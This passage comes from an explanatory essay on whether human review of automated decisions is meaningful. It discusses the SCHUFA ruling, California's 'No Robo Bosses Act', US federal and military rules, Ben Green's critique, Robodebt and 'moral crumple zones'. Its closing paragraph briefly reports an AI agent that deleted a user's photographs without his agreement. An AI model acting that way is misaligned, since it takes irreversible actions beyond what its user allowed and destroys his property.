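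Because the rule covers decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organization might seem able to avoid it by having an employee sign each one. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

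The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

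Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a finding about how banks treated low scores. If a bank regularly lent to people with low scores after examining their finances, the same score might not count as a decision.

### When a signature is real review

The SCHUFA ruling concerned the status of the score, so it doesn't define adequate human review. European data protection authorities had addressed that question in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018. The guidelines call for more than token oversight. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

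Under this test, a loan officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button isn't meaningfully reviewing the decision. She may have the formal power to overrule the score but, like Davidov, has no basis for disagreeing with it.

How often a reviewer agrees with a system can be a misleading measure of human review. Suppose software refuses 1,000 loans, 20 of them wrongly, and two officers each reverse 20 refusals, so both agree with the software 98% of the time. One officer reads the applications and reverses 16 of the wrong refusals. The other chooses at random to look independent, and would on average reverse fewer than one of them.

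How often officers agree with the software therefore measures its influence, which mattered in the SCHUFA case, but not the quality of the review. To measure quality, the bank needs to find out what each officer does when the software is wrong, for example by planting refusals it knows to be mistaken. It should also record what information the officer opened and how long she spent on the case. These records can expose a false review more easily than prove a good one, since someone can keep a document open for ten minutes without reading it.

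### Rules in the United States

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", comes closer to defining what a reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

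National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that identifies an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds in the employee's file that he is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output to discipline him.

The law lets the reviewer use either the system's own data or other information. In this example, a reviewer who checked only the timecards would confirm that the employee was away and miss the mistake. The leave record reveals the mistake because the software hadn't taken that record into account.

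An employer that relied primarily on such a system must also inform the employee of this in writing, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name someone the employee can contact. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that a violation can bring a $500 civil penalty and that remedies can include reinstating the employee. For a large employer, reinstatement is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

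The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could claim that software was only one of several factors. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* also notes that in 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions.

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, train the people who operate them, provide human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive the requirements in some cases. As with the SCHUFA ruling and the California law, whether the requirements apply depends on how heavily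 people rely on the output, which an outsider can seldom observe.

The US military's rule for autonomous weapons leaves the most room for interpretation. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander might choose the area, the time and the kind of target in advance, then let the weapon select and attack individual targets. Supporters of this flexibility can point to missile defense, where missiles may arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. But outsiders have little basis for judging whether a particular weapon complies, because the word "appropriate" is so vague.

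### Do these rules ask for something people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the system's mistakes.

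The experiments on reviewers' accuracy support Green's first point mainly where the system is better than the reviewer. His second point doesn't depend on average accuracy, because even a fairly good reviewer can give an agency an excuse to buy a system it should have rejected.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. For the hiring software, this would mean testing managers on planted errors before buying the product, instead of assuming they will notice a bad ranking.

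Green's proposal is more demanding than a rule requiring a signature, and it would slow the purchase of useful systems as well as bad ones. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could reasonably interpret that word as requiring evidence that oversight works, which would bring the Act closer to Green's proposal without new legislation.

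### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A person may deserve human review even if it doesn't reduce errors. One reason is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone consider the challenge. For example, an employee can tell a reviewer that he was on leave, which a timecard system may be unable to consider.

Another reason for human review is dignity. As the Court of Justice described it, SCHUFA's scoring places a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the others did. Even if these predictions are accurate on average, she can reasonably object to losing a loan because of what other people did, and want someone to look at her own circumstances.

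People also have an interest in decisions being made by someone who has to give reasons and can face consequences. Software can produce an explanation, but nobody can discipline it or vote it out of office.

These arguments support a right to reach a person, which is different from having a person check every output. Checking 1,000 loan refusals for three minutes each takes 50 hours. If 50 applicants appeal, those 50 hours would give each of them an hour with someone who can listen and investigate. An appeal also brings in new information, which a quick check of the data already on file usually doesn't.

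Appeals only work if people make them, and someone who is ill, speaks another language or doesn't know that the decision is wrong may never do so. A harmful action such as an arrest may also be over before an appeal begins.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to find and disprove the government's mistakes. It began in 2015 and looked for recipients who had earned more than they reported. It used simple automation rather than AI. The system divided annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the result with what people had reported for each fortnight.

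Suppose a woman had no work and received benefits for the first half of the year, then earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The system would treat her honest reports as false and calculate a debt.

Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records, which would have cleared her. Robodebt largely replaced this step with a request that recipients prove their past earnings, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't, the scheme could use the average.

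When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Requiring an official to sign each debt notice wouldn't have prevented the wrong debts. The arithmetic was correct, so an official who accepted averaging as proof would have approved them. The missing safeguard was a person who obtained the pay records. Appeals weren't enough either. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that an average didn't prove a debt, but the government kept using the method until 2019. A right to contest a decision protects other people only if someone uses successful appeals to correct the system.

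### Who takes the blame

Human review can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

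One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators made mistakes, but they were working with misleading information from a panel that other people had designed.

Reviewers can still be at fault, even if Elish's argument is right. A manager who sees proof of an employee's leave and still approves his dismissal has made her own mistake. But if her employer gave her 200 cases to approve in an hour, or the provider designed a screen that hid the leave record, most of the responsibility should move to whoever made that choice. The AI Act makes this division possible by giving providers and deployers separate duties, and the logs could help establish what the manager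 saw.

Private users of AI agents may have less protection. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to an agent that tidies a home computer, because that isn't among the high-risk uses described above. After Davidov's agent deleted photographs he hadn't agreed to delete, one headline called him a "blundering husband".
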